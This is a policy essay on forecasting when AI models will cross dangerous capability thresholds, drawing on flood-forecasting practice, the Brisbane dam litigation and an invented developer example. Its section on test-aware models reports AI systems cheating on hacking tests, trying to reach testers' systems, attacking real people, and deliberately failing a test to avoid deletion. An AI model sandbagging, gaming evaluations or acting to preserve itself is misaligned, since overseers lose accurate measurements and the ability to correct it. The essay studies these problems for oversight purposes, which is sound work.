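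The 10th percentile is the date by which the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a crossing. For a company that has agreed to act at 10 percent, this date is much more useful than the median. But if a crossing might never happen, the higher percentiles may not exist. In the earlier example of ten river curves, only six went above the flood level, so there was no day by which the chance of a flood reached 90 percent. A forecaster required to give a 90th percentile would have to make up a date. Giving probabilities for fixed dates avoids this problem.

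The template also includes a cyberattack threshold that someone could forecast. A model reaches it when it can solve, with 50 percent reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The measurement and the threshold are on the same scale, as they are for the river at Hawkins. But solving a hacking challenge is not the same as shutting down a power grid, and METR notes that there is no clear way to convert benchmark scores into real-world harm.

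Under the template, the developer must have stronger security for a model's weights before it develops a model that reaches this tier, and must be ready to check users' identities before it gives outsiders access to the model's advanced hacking abilities. The developer can test the finished model to find out whether it needs the identity checks, but by then it is too late to protect the weights during development. The developer can meet the security requirement only by forecasting, before development starts, whether the model will reach the tier.

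METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is another template, meant for companies that are well behind the leaders. Under it, staff regularly give the chief executive and the rest of the organization forecasts of when a model may reach a threshold, and an outside auditor receives test scores and estimates every three to six months. The company also publishes the scores below which it is confident that a model isn't dangerous, and the scores it would expect from a model that had just reached the threshold. Outsiders could use these figures to turn an ordinary benchmark forecast into a rough forecast of when a model will reach the threshold.

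### Forecasting an announcement instead of a capability

People outside a company can forecast threshold crossings too, but often the only evidence everyone will accept for settling those forecasts is the company's own announcement. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, asks when Anthropic will report that a system has reached either of two levels of risk in AI research. In late 2025 the site's forecasts were August 2027 for the lower level and February 2028 for the higher one, based on only two forecasters. Anthropic replaced its system of levels in February 2026, so anyone settling the question will have to decide what the old levels correspond to.

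A more recent forecast has the same difficulty. FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination* gives a 78 percent chance that Anthropic will do so before May 21, 2027. Anthropic must either state that a model has crossed one of its next thresholds or activate safeguards of the corresponding level for the answer to be yes. Its November 10 announcement that it had met its research threshold didn't count because the announcement was about the company's overall progress and named no model.

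Much of the reasoning behind the 78 percent concerns Anthropic's publication schedule. FutureSearch expects a new Risk Report around February 2027 and notes that Anthropic aims to have comprehensive monitoring of its AI development by January 1. The main reasons for doubt are delays and wording. Managers might describe new protections as a policy update, or legal liability might make them more cautious about formal declarations.

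The 78 percent therefore reveals little about what the models will be able to do. A forecast of an announcement combines two possibilities:

P(announcement) = P(crossed) × P(announcement, if crossed) + P(not crossed) × P(announcement, if not crossed)

Two forecasters can give the same probability that Anthropic will announce new safeguards while disagreeing about how likely a model is to have crossed a capability threshold by the deadline. Suppose the first thinks a crossing is 90 percent likely, and puts the chance of an announcement at 80 percent if a model has crossed and 60 percent if none has. The overall chance of an announcement is then 78 percent. The second thinks a crossing is only 40 percent likely but expects the company to be more cautious, with a 90 percent chance of an announcement after a crossing and 70 percent without one. The overall chance is again 78 percent. These inputs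 are invented, but a company can announce safeguards without finding that a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.

Some forecasters ask about the later effects of AI capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chances of an AI-caused catastrophe, the financial losses from cybercrime, and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. These questions are easier to settle than questions about the capabilities themselves, but the answers would come too late to help a developer decide when to start work on safeguards. To forecast a capability directly, people need a threshold that someone outside the company can test.

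### A format based on flood practice

The parts of such a forecast could follow the practice of flood services fairly closely. A developer would publish one of these for each threshold, perhaps every three months:

| Part | What it contains | Flood counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The exact wording, a measurable sign of crossing, and who will settle the question | Flood stage at a named gauge |
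| Present estimate | Probability that the developer's best existing model, released or not, is already above the threshold | Current river level |
| Crossing forecast | Probability that the developer will have a model above the threshold by now or within 3, 6 and 12 months | Chance that the river will have flooded by the end of each day |
| Evidence | Test results, and how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance | Rainfall and gauge readings |
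| Assumptions | Planned training runs and expected improvements in methods | Expected rain and planned releases from dams |
| Decision | Trigger probability for each precaution, whether the forecast has reached it, and what the company is doing | Flood warning |
| Archive | All past forecasts, with outcomes and scores | Verification record |

The crossing forecast has to include the chance that the present model is already above the threshold. Suppose a developer puts that chance at 8 percent. If the present model is below the threshold, there is a 25 percent chance that a new one will cross within six months. The six-month figure is then

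1 − (0.92 × 0.75) = 31 percent

If the present estimate were 45 percent instead of 8, the six-month figure would be 59 percent. Today a developer with either estimate could say only that it "cannot rule out" a crossing.

Forecasting a threshold defined by harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, requires two estimates: the chance that a model will reach a certain test score, and the chance that a model with that score would give real help. People who study AI trends can make the first estimate, but the second requires biologists. Tests could show within months whether a model reaches the score, but finding out whether it gives real help might require a laboratory trial.

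Readers also need enough of the evidence to check a company's summary of it. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer. METR wrote that, based only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer choices, and more leading indicators, signs that appear before progress shows up in finished models.

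A forecast's stated assumptions should include the training schedule, because a developer partly controls when its next model arrives. Anthropic's training delay in November 2026 presumably moved some of the probability of crossing a threshold from one quarter to the next. River forecasters similarly account for the water that dam operators plan to hold back or release. If the operators change the plan, people checking the forecast later can see that the rainfall estimate didn't cause the error.

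The decision should go in a separate statement, signed by the people who made it. On large American rivers, a local office can't change the official forecast to suit its warning, and a developer could follow the same rule. Executives who think the forecasters are too pessimistic could explain why they disagree, but the forecasters' number would stay on the record. The statement should also give the probability that would trigger each precaution, agreed in advance as it was for the Jamuna River in Bangladesh.

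Developers would need to keep every forecast, including those they later revised. To trace how Anthropic's view of its research threshold changed in the fall of 2026, Zinner had to compare three versions of a prospectus. The last version dropped a sentence stating that the company hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the new determination. Anthropic is more open about its plans for safety work. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it reported moving the deadline for the first phase of one research project from May 15 to September 30, 2026, and explained that it had given priority to another goal. A forecast archive could record each change and the reason for it in the same way.

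The date of each forecast matters as well. The AI Futures Project reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its staff, came 41st out of 413 people who predicted AI progress in 2025. Among the 138 who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, he came eighth. Without the dates, people who answered later would seem to be better forecasters, partly because they had more information. If a company rewrites a threshold, the archive should keep scoring old forecasts against the old wording so that the company can't erase a bad forecast by changing the question.

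### A worked example

This example is invented except for the threshold, which comes from METR's template. A developer called Alder wants to know when one of its models will be able to solve, with 50 percent reliability, hacking challenges that take an expert eight hours. It has promised not to release such a model without identity checks on users and stronger security for the weights. These safeguards take four months to build, and Alder publishes a forecast every three months.

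On each forecast date, Alder can start building the safeguards or wait. If it waits, it will next decide in three months, and the safeguards will be ready four months after that at the earliest. The most useful figure for this decision is therefore the chance of a crossing within seven months, the building time plus the gap between forecasts. If Alder updated its forecast monthly, it would need to look only five months ahead.

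Starting work on the safeguards now instead of waiting three months would cost Alder $3 million, mostly because engineers would leave other work. If a model crosses the threshold within seven months, starting now would save an average of $15 million, because the finished model would spend less time unused while Alder completed the safeguards. The cost-loss ratio is $3 million divided by $15 million, or 0.2, so Alder starts building when the probability of a crossing within seven months reaches 20 percent. If Alder also counted the harm that thieves could do with a poorly protected model, it would start at a lower probability.

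Alder has a second trigger for using the safeguards once they exist. It applies them to any model with at least a 5 percent chance of being above the threshold.

| Forecast issued | Present model is above | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 7 months | Within 12 months | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | 1% | 4% | 10% | 13% | 30% | Wait |
| April 1 | 2% | 10% | 25% | 30% | 55% | Start building |
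| July 1 | 4% | 30% | 50% | 54% | 75% | Keep building |

When Alder starts work on the safeguards on April 1, it is 98 percent sure that its current model is below the threshold. It finishes them on August 1. A new model completes training on September 15, and the first tests suggest a 35 percent chance that it is above the threshold. That is well over 5 percent, so Alder releases the model with the safeguards on, without having to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

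The following spring, outside testers try the September model with better tools, and it solves half of the eight-hour challenges. They conclude that Alder crossed the threshold on September 15, about six weeks after the safeguards were ready. If the trigger had been 50 percent, Alder would have started building the safeguards in July and finished on November 1, more than six weeks late. If it had waited for the September tests, the safeguards would not have been ready until mid-January.

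The testers' finding also settles the nine forecasts for fixed dates. The table gives the squared error of each, which is its Brier score:

| Forecast issued | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | 4%, no crossing: 0.002 | 10%, no crossing: 0.010 | 30%, crossing: 0.490 |
| April 1 | 10%, no crossing: 0.010 | 25%, crossing: 0.563 | 55%, crossing: 0.203 |
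| July 1 | 30%, crossing: 0.490 | 50%, crossing: 0.250 | 75%, crossing: 0.063 |

Alder's forecasters scored 0.23 on average, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50 percent every time. They expected the crossing to come later than it did, but they still gave enough warning because the trigger was low.

Nine scores from a single crossing are far from nine independent tests, so they aren't enough to conclude that the forecasters are always too slow. Alder was also somewhat lucky. If the new model had been ready in June, it would have sat unused until August. Alder accepted that risk in January, when it decided a 13 percent chance was too low to act on. If no model had crossed the threshold all year, the company would have spent $3 million on starting early but would still have had the safeguards for a later model.

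### Objections to publishing

A probability gives executives more to argue about than a verdict does. If the trigger is 20 percent and the forecast reaches 22, somebody can suggest that the trigger should have been 25. The best protection is for the developer to publish both numbers and promise to start work when the forecast reaches the trigger. People who know nothing about hacking can then compare the two and ask whether work has started. The developer could also commit to announcing any increase in a trigger at least one forecast before it takes effect, and to applying safeguards to any model that passes a stated test score, whatever the forecast.

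These promises would still be weak if a company could set them aside whenever a competitor released something dangerous. Some safety frameworks have clauses for this situation. In July 2026 the AI Office told a taskforce of companies that signed the European code that they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. A company that used such a clause could at least publish its forecast unchanged and state that it was overriding its own trigger.

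Another worry is that "30 percent" may suggest forecasters know more than they do. But the decision often doesn't depend on the exact figure. In April, Alder would have started building at any seven-month probability from 20 percent up. Developers now leave their cutoffs unstated, which doesn't make them more accurate. Developers could show the uncertainty in a forecast by publishing the spread of several forecasters' answers as well as the median. If half the answers fell between 15 and 45 percent, readers would see that the case for acting was reasonable but not overwhelming.

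The worry is more serious for very small probabilities, which no track record can check. There, a developer should probably publish "below 1 percent" and explain its decision on other grounds, such as the cost of permanent protection.

Forecasters who work for the developer might also understate the danger, because a forecast of 20 percent commits Alder to months of work and one of 18 percent does not. Scoring would eventually expose a large bias. Suppose a company forecasts a 15 percent chance of crossing each of ten unrelated thresholds, and five are crossed. If the forecasts were right, five or more crossings would happen only about once in a hundred such sets. But unrelated thresholds are rare, and it could take years to collect ten outcomes. A small bias, such as forecasting 18 percent instead of 22, might never show up in the scores, even though it would be enough to avoid the trigger.

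An outside estimate would work faster. The auditor in METR's template for less advanced developers sees the company's estimates every few months and could publish its own probability alongside them. METR played a similar role when it worked out the factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private Risk Report. Forecasters without access could estimate the same probability from public evidence. A company whose figure was much lower than theirs would have to explain what it knew that they didn't.

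Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some of this evidence private. If the three-month probability jumps from 10 to 60 percent, competitors and investors can guess that a powerful model is nearly finished. A company could send its three-month forecast to a regulator and publish only the longer-range ones, or release the detailed evidence a year later, when it would be less useful to competitors. The European code already provides for confidential estimates, so developers could follow it for the sensitive part. The auditor would then need to confirm publicly whether the private forecast had reached the trigger.

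Several developers could also combine their forecasts so that nobody could identify any one company's plans. The combined forecast should estimate the chance that at least one company will cross the threshold, which is what a government preparing for AI-assisted attacks needs to know. Averaging the companies' forecasts can understate this chance. If five companies each have a 10 percent chance of crossing within six months, the average is 10 percent, but the chance that at least one will cross is 41 percent if their chances are independent. It falls to 10 percent if they all depend on the same breakthrough and would cross together. A combined forecast would not show whether a particular company had kept its promise, so it could supplement company forecasts but not replace them.

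Lawyers may advise a company against publishing a forecast. If the company had forecast a 40 percent chance of a dangerous capability and someone later used its model in an attack, the forecast would become evidence that the company had foreseen the risk. Investors who relied on a forecast that proved wrong could also sue. American securities law protects many company forecasts that carry suitable warnings, but not those made in an initial public offering, so a company preparing to go public has more reason than usual to be vague.

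Silence carries a legal risk too. Anthropic disclosed its November determination about the research threshold in a prospectus, which is meant to inform investors about matters including serious risks. A dated forecast could also help a company in court if it showed that the company acted as soon as the probability reached the trigger. Lawmakers could reduce the remaining risk by protecting forecasts made in good faith. The *Code of Practice* offers a precedent. Its signatories recognize that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and it treats information about future plans sent to the AI Office as subject to change. But protection for forecasts shouldn't cover a company that publishes one, reaches its trigger and does nothing.

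Publishing might also encourage rivals. A forecast that a leading company has a 70 percent chance of automating much of its research within a year could lead competitors to hurry and governments to fund them. Leaving out the methods would withhold the most useful technical information, but a credible date alone can speed up a race. Much of this information is already public, because METR publishes its measurements and companies announce their strongest models. An official forecast would still add something new, especially about unreleased models.

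For biological and cyber thresholds, the benefits of warning others seem likely to outweigh this drawback, because laboratories, hospitals and software companies can use the lead time to strengthen their defenses. The objection is stronger for thresholds about AI research, since a faster race is part of the danger and outsiders have fewer ways to protect themselves. For those thresholds, a developer might publish only the twelve-month probability and send the shorter-range forecasts to governments and an auditor. Competitors would then learn less about its next model, and officials would still have some time to respond.

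## Where does the flood comparison fail?

The format Alder used borrows from river forecasting at almost every step, and some of what it borrows depends on facts about rivers that don't hold for AI models.

### Nobody can read off the outcome

Anyone could check the Hawkins forecast against the river gauge that weekend. Alder's threshold, a success rate on hacking challenges, could be measured almost as directly. There is no comparable measurement for a threshold such as giving a novice significant help with a biological weapon, so nobody may ever be able to score a forecast of when a model will cross it.

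In Uganda, researchers could date past floods from newspaper articles. AI developers can't rely on a similar record to tell whether a model has crossed a biological threshold. If the model's safeguards work, no attack follows, and the record looks the same as it would for a harmless model. News reports could reveal the crossing only after the developer had failed to prevent an attack.

Even a capability test that looks like a river gauge gives different readings depending on how people run it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models before and after release, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Standard tests limit how much computing power a model can use on a task. A tight limit makes a score too low. AISI found that raising the limit changed how capable models appeared and how fast the best models seemed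 to be improving. It also found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Undetected cheating makes a score too high. AISI reported that in one test, which staff had mistakenly made impossible to solve, the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's own systems.

One partial repair is to have a panel of outside experts settle each forecast with a probability instead of a yes or no. If the panel later decides there is a chance q that the model had crossed, then a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of

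q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

If the panel says 80 percent, a forecaster who had said 30 percent scores 0.41, and one who had said 70 percent scores 0.17. Lower scores are better, and the best possible is 0.16, for a forecast of exactly 80 percent. The panel can therefore rank forecasters without a gauge, but only by how well they agree with the panel. If the panel underestimates what models can do, forecasters who make the same mistake will score well.

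Careful rules about testing can reduce the problem of having no true gauge when a threshold is defined by a test. But when a threshold is defined by harm, forecasts lack the main reason people trust flood forecasts, which is a long record of comparisons with the river. Such a forecast is an expert opinion expressed as a number. It can still be useful, but a developer shouldn't describe it as calibrated.

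### Too few crossings

A river floods again and again, but a developer crosses each capability threshold only once. After that there is nothing left to forecast.

Flood planners sometimes have few examples too. In Bangladesh they tested their triggers on more than thirty years of records, which contained only five floods high enough to count. They could still rely on the five-day forecast because forecasters had measured its typical error on many other days. AI forecasters can do something similar by adding lower marks. They could forecast when a model will solve hacking challenges of one, two and four hours, as well as eight. Four marks for each of two skills, across five developers, would give them forty crossings on which to measure their error.

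Forty crossings are worth much less than forty independent tests, because one new training method can push every company's models past several marks at once. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent tests:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of crossings and ρ is the average correlation between the forecast errors. Forty crossings are worth about eight independent ones if ρ is 0.1, and about three if ρ is 0.3. One storm can also cause errors at every gauge in a river basin, but the next storm provides a largely fresh test.

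The shortage matters less for decisions about cheap precautions, because a low trigger can make up for mediocre forecasts, as it did for Alder. A developer that wanted to justify waiting with a forecast would need a much better forecasting record than anyone is likely to have soon.

### Models that recognize tests

Reading a gauge doesn't change a river's level, but AI models can often detect that they are being tested, and testers worry that some behave differently as a result.

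In April 2026, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* described tests in which models worked as research agents at imaginary AI companies. No model started sabotaging research of its own accord in any of the 297 scenarios. But when asked, every model could reliably tell the scenarios from real use, so AISI couldn't rule out that the models had behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

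Models that recognize a test usually don't say so. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 percent and 11 percent. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs. That figure isn't comparable with the 72 and 80 percent, because considering the possibility is different from correctly identifying a test.

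A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models on their best behavior would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose moved the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. Part of the problem may therefore be that models guess wrongly what testers want.

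Other results point the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt opened with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

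Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little indication of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. A flood forecaster needs to know both the size and the direction of a gauge's error to correct for it, for example by adding a foot when the gauge always reads a foot low.

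Most of these findings concern how models behave, but a capability threshold depends on what they can do, and a model might deliberately score low when tested. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Forecasters have to allow for models holding back on tests like those, though the results above don't show that current models do.

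Suppose a threshold is set at a test score of 90, and four successive models could score 40, 50, 60 and 70. At that pace, the second model after these will reach the threshold. If the four models hold back by 0, 3, 6 and 9 points, their measured scores will be 40, 47, 54 and 61, and the trend will put the threshold more than four models away. This growing error more than doubles the apparent lead time, whereas a constant error would have lengthened it only a little.

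Holding back also makes a low score less reassuring. In the earlier example, a model had a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, 20 percent of harmless models passed the test, and a fail ruled out danger. If half of the dangerous models deliberately fail, a fail lowers the chance of danger only to 6.5 percent. A developer that applied safeguards at 5 percent or more would then have to apply them whether the model passed or failed.

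Testers can still learn a good deal from high scores, provided they check for cheating, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks. Bad behavior is informative too. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to count bad behavior as important evidence even when a model thinks the situation is simulated.

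The best available check on low scores is to compare how models behave in tests and in real use. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two, and developers could publish it with their forecasts. But real users seldom ask for help with a biological weapon, so the comparison is weakest for the most dangerous abilities. Apollo Research (2026) also expects the problem to become harder to detect as models get better at concealing that they recognize a test. This difference between rivers and AI probably weakens the case for publishing forecasts more than any other, because the panel, the lower marks and any outside testers all depend on the same test results.

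### The forecaster makes the rain

An AI developer influences the outcome it forecasts, because it decides how large a model to train and when to release it, whereas river forecasters have no control over storms. The developer also has a reason to forecast low, since predicting high capability can mean months of work or a delayed launch. River forecasters earn nothing extra by predicting a low crest. The developer also writes the threshold, and Anthropic reworded its own several times in 2026.

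This can skew a forecast even if everyone is honest. Suppose five defensible methods put Alder's chance of a crossing at 14, 17, 20, 23 and 26 percent. If its forecasters choose 14 or 17 percent, both below the company's 20 percent trigger, Alder saves $3 million for now, and nobody outside can show that they chose wrongly.

Control also makes forecasting easier. A weather forecaster can't know whether it will rain in three months, but Alder knows when its next training run will start and roughly how much computing power it will use. Its own staff could probably make a better forecast than anyone else, but they also have the strongest reason to shade the result.

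Outside review can reduce the problem. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. The approval power makes it harder for executives to pick a friendly reviewer. But a reviewer who receives a finished report can mostly just check whether the company's choices were defensible, and all five choices in the example above were defensible.

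### A released capability doesn't recede

The Weather Service expected the Sabine to fall below flood stage by Sunday afternoon, less than two days after rising above it. A released AI capability can last much longer. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw the model or add a classifier when something goes wrong, but no developer can recall weights that people have downloaded.

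Under the cost-loss rule, the trigger for delaying a release depends on how long the harm would last. Suppose a dangerous model would do $10 million of harm a month, and a delay long enough to prevent this costs $6 million. If the developer would notice the harm and withdraw the model after three months, the delay avoids a $30 million loss, so it is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 20 percent. If the weights are public and the harm continues for five years, the delay avoids a $600 million loss, and the trigger falls to 1 percent. Few forecasters could tell a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent one, so a developer planning to publish weights needs direct evidence that the model is harmless.

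Caution by the leading companies only postpones the problem. AISI found that two models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a closed model crosses a hacking threshold in January and the gap holds, people will be able to download a model about as good at hacking between May and August.

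Safeguards built into a downloadable model may not last. In October 2026 AISI tested open protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The removal worked, but AISI warned that users might undo its effect by training the models further.

None of this makes forecasting less useful, and in one respect a threshold-crossing forecast suits AI better than it suits a river. The chance that a river will have flooded by Friday stays high after the water has gone down, which can confuse people who want to know whether the road is open. An AI capability normally stays once it has arrived, so the cumulative probability is the one people need.

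### Who can act on the warning?

The Weather Service warns farmers so that they can protect themselves, but an AI developer mostly has to restrain itself. For decisions such as securing a model's weights or delaying its release, a private forecast would work as well as a public one. Publishing the forecast would mainly let outsiders check whether the developer had kept its promises.

Other people can do more when they have time. Suppose a hospital needs ten months to replace vulnerable computer systems, and Alder forecasts a probable crossing in six months. If Alder's safeguards hold, attackers will have to wait until a downloadable model catches up, perhaps four to seven months later. The hospital then has ten to thirteen months, which is just enough. Outsiders can work out their own deadline by adding the estimated delay to the forecast of the first crossing.

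Some organizations that forecast floods can also act on their forecasts. A dam operator forecasts how high the water will rise and also decides how much to release, so it resembles an AI developer more closely than a weather service does.

### Brisbane and the Wivenhoe Dam, 2011

Seqwater, a public authority in Queensland, Australia, owns two dams upstream of Brisbane. The upper dam, Somerset, releases its water into the lower one, Wivenhoe, which is on the Brisbane River. The dams store drinking water and hold back floods. These purposes conflict because water that engineers release to make room for rain is lost to the city if the rain never comes. About half of the river's catchment lies below Wivenhoe, where two large tributaries, Lockyer Creek and the Bremer River, join the main river before it reaches the city.

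Flood engineers ran the dams under a written manual. Their first priority was to keep the dams from failing, their second to keep urban areas from flooding, and their third to keep rural bridges open. The manual listed the flow at which each bridge would go under water and the highest flow that urban areas could take. The engineers chose a strategy by predicting how high the lake behind the dam would rise.

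Torrential rain fell in early January 2011, most heavily from January 9 to 11. By January 11 the engineers had to release large amounts of water to keep Wivenhoe Dam from failing. The water joined high flows from the tributaries, and large parts of Brisbane and the nearby city of Ipswich flooded. The dam's releases made up between 39 and 51 percent of the peak flow at Moggill, just upstream of the urban area, according to the NSW Supreme Court's *Judgment Summary* (2019).

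In 2014 Rodriguez & Sons, which owned a flooded sporting goods store, brought a class action in a New South Wales court on behalf of thousands of people and businesses. It sued Seqwater, the state of Queensland and SunWater, another public body. Between them, the three employed the four engineers who had run the dams. The company argued that the engineers should have released water days earlier, when forecasters were already predicting heavy rain.

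The trial judge agreed in November 2019. The manual required the engineers to use rain forecasts, but the judge found that they had based releases on "rain on the ground", meaning rain that had already fallen, and had given too much weight to keeping the bridges open. The judge found that the engineers had systematically failed to apply a manual they had drafted themselves, and didn't accept that these were reasonable mistakes made under pressure.

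An AI developer that waits for test results before it starts on safeguards is acting like the engineers, who based their decisions on rain that had already fallen. Their options were worse because they started late, and they had to release more water when the river below was already full.

Seqwater appealed. SunWater and the state had settled with the claimants, and a judge approved that settlement on May 4, 2021, according to Maurice Blackburn, the claimants' law firm. In September 2021 three appeal judges overturned the ruling against Seqwater. Their decision is 324 pages long, as *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision* (2021), an account for water engineers, notes. The NSW Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021) sets out where the two courts differed:

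| Question | Trial, 2019 | Appeal, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the engineers have to take rain forecasts into account? | Yes | Yes |
| Did they have to predict the lake's level as if they would release no water? | Yes | No |
| When was Seqwater liable? | If its engineers fell short of a reasonably competent flood engineer | Only if no public authority could properly have thought its conduct reasonable |
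| Was it liable? | Yes, for half of the damages | No |

So Seqwater won for reasons other than forecasts being optional. One reason was that Queensland law sets a lower standard of care for public authorities. Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*, a note by the state government's lawyers, discusses this standard. Another reason was the assumption about releases, on which the trial judge had based the findings of negligence for January 6 to 9.

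Whether a forecast includes the planned response matters for AI too. In an invented example, a lake stands at 67 meters, and the coming rain would raise it to 70 if the gates stayed shut. The engineers plan to release enough water to hold it at 68.5, and the strategy for protecting the city begins at 69. If their forecast includes the planned releases, the predicted level stays below 69 and they can keep to the milder strategy. If it leaves them out, the predicted level is 70 and they have to switch. Including the releases is slightly circular, because the strategy determines the releases, which determine the predicted level, which determines the strategy.

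A developer's forecast can also depend on how the developer plans to respond to it. Suppose Alder has a 40 percent chance of crossing a capability threshold within seven months if it trains its next model on schedule, but only 10 percent if it delays. It plans to delay, so it publishes 10 percent, which is below the 20 percent that would trigger work on safeguards. A month later it drops the delay, but it hasn't started that work. The simplest fix is to publish both figures and tie the trigger to the one that assumes no delay. People could then score whichever forecast matched what the company did, and a delay wouldn't make a good forecast look like a false alarm.

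According to the trial judgment, *Rodriguez & Sons v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Auth* (2019), the manual didn't have the force of law, but it shaped the engineers' duty to people downstream and protected the dam's owner from liability if the engineers complied with it. That protection is a strong reason to follow a rule, and lawmakers could offer AI developers something similar for keeping to a published trigger. But the appeal judges asked whether the engineers had acted on a reading of the manual that was reasonably open to them. Under that approach, an operator benefits from ambiguity in its rules, so a developer that drafts its own thresholds has a reason to leave them vague.

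A dam operator is an imperfect match for an AI developer because Seqwater couldn't stop the rain, while a developer can decide not to train a model. The appeal judges also noted that Seqwater had no members who stood to benefit from how it carried out its functions, whereas an AI company has shareholders. Courts can also reconstruct a flood better than they could reconstruct an AI disaster. The judges went through the engineers' decisions shift by shift, and the trial judge accepted a computer simulation of the river in which earlier water releases kept the store dry. Nobody has a comparable simulation of what would have happened if a company had released an AI system three months later. Even with such detailed evidence, the Seqwater appeal ended more than ten years after the flood, and a similar delay would be far too long to influence how a company handles its next few models.

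### What could independent forecasters fix?

An outside body, with no launch to protect, could take over the parts of the job where a developer's interests do the most harm. It could write the question, keep the wording fixed, archive every forecast and appoint the panel that settles them. It could also ask several companies the same question, which no company can do for its competitors. But it couldn't make a harm-based threshold as directly measurable as a river level, or prevent a model from behaving differently when it detects a test, and it would have no power to hold back a release.

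An outside forecaster of AI capabilities would need to know what the developer is planning. Someone who forecasts the river in Brisbane from rainfall, without knowing how much water Wivenhoe Dam will release, could be wrong about roughly half of the peak. A forecaster who doesn't know when a company will start its next training run is in a similar position. A useful outside forecast would require access to the strongest internal model with its safeguards off, enough computing power to test it properly, the training schedule, and records of how the model behaves in real use.

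Companies mostly decide how much of this to share, and a tester who could lose access has a reason to be lenient. Legal powers would help. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The rules for evaluators chosen by companies were less settled in June 2026, when the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and well qualified such evaluators should be.

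Public testers can also have to stop testing. After the incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its testing around the start of October, after it tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. The pause was sensible, but companies kept developing models in the meantime. A forecasting system that relied on AISI alone would have had no new test results for its most dangerous category.

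Outside forecasters have biases too. A group that raises money by warning about AI may lean high, while one that depends on a company's goodwill may lean low. It is therefore safer to use an outside forecast alongside the developer's than to replace the developer's with it, and to have a rule for when the two disagree. Suppose the trigger is 20 percent, Alder forecasts 18, and the outsiders forecast 35. If the rule is to act when either forecast reaches the trigger, Alder starts building. This rule leads to more false alarms. If each forecaster would wrongly reach the trigger one time in ten, and their errors are independent, the company would start too early 19 percent of the time instead of 10.
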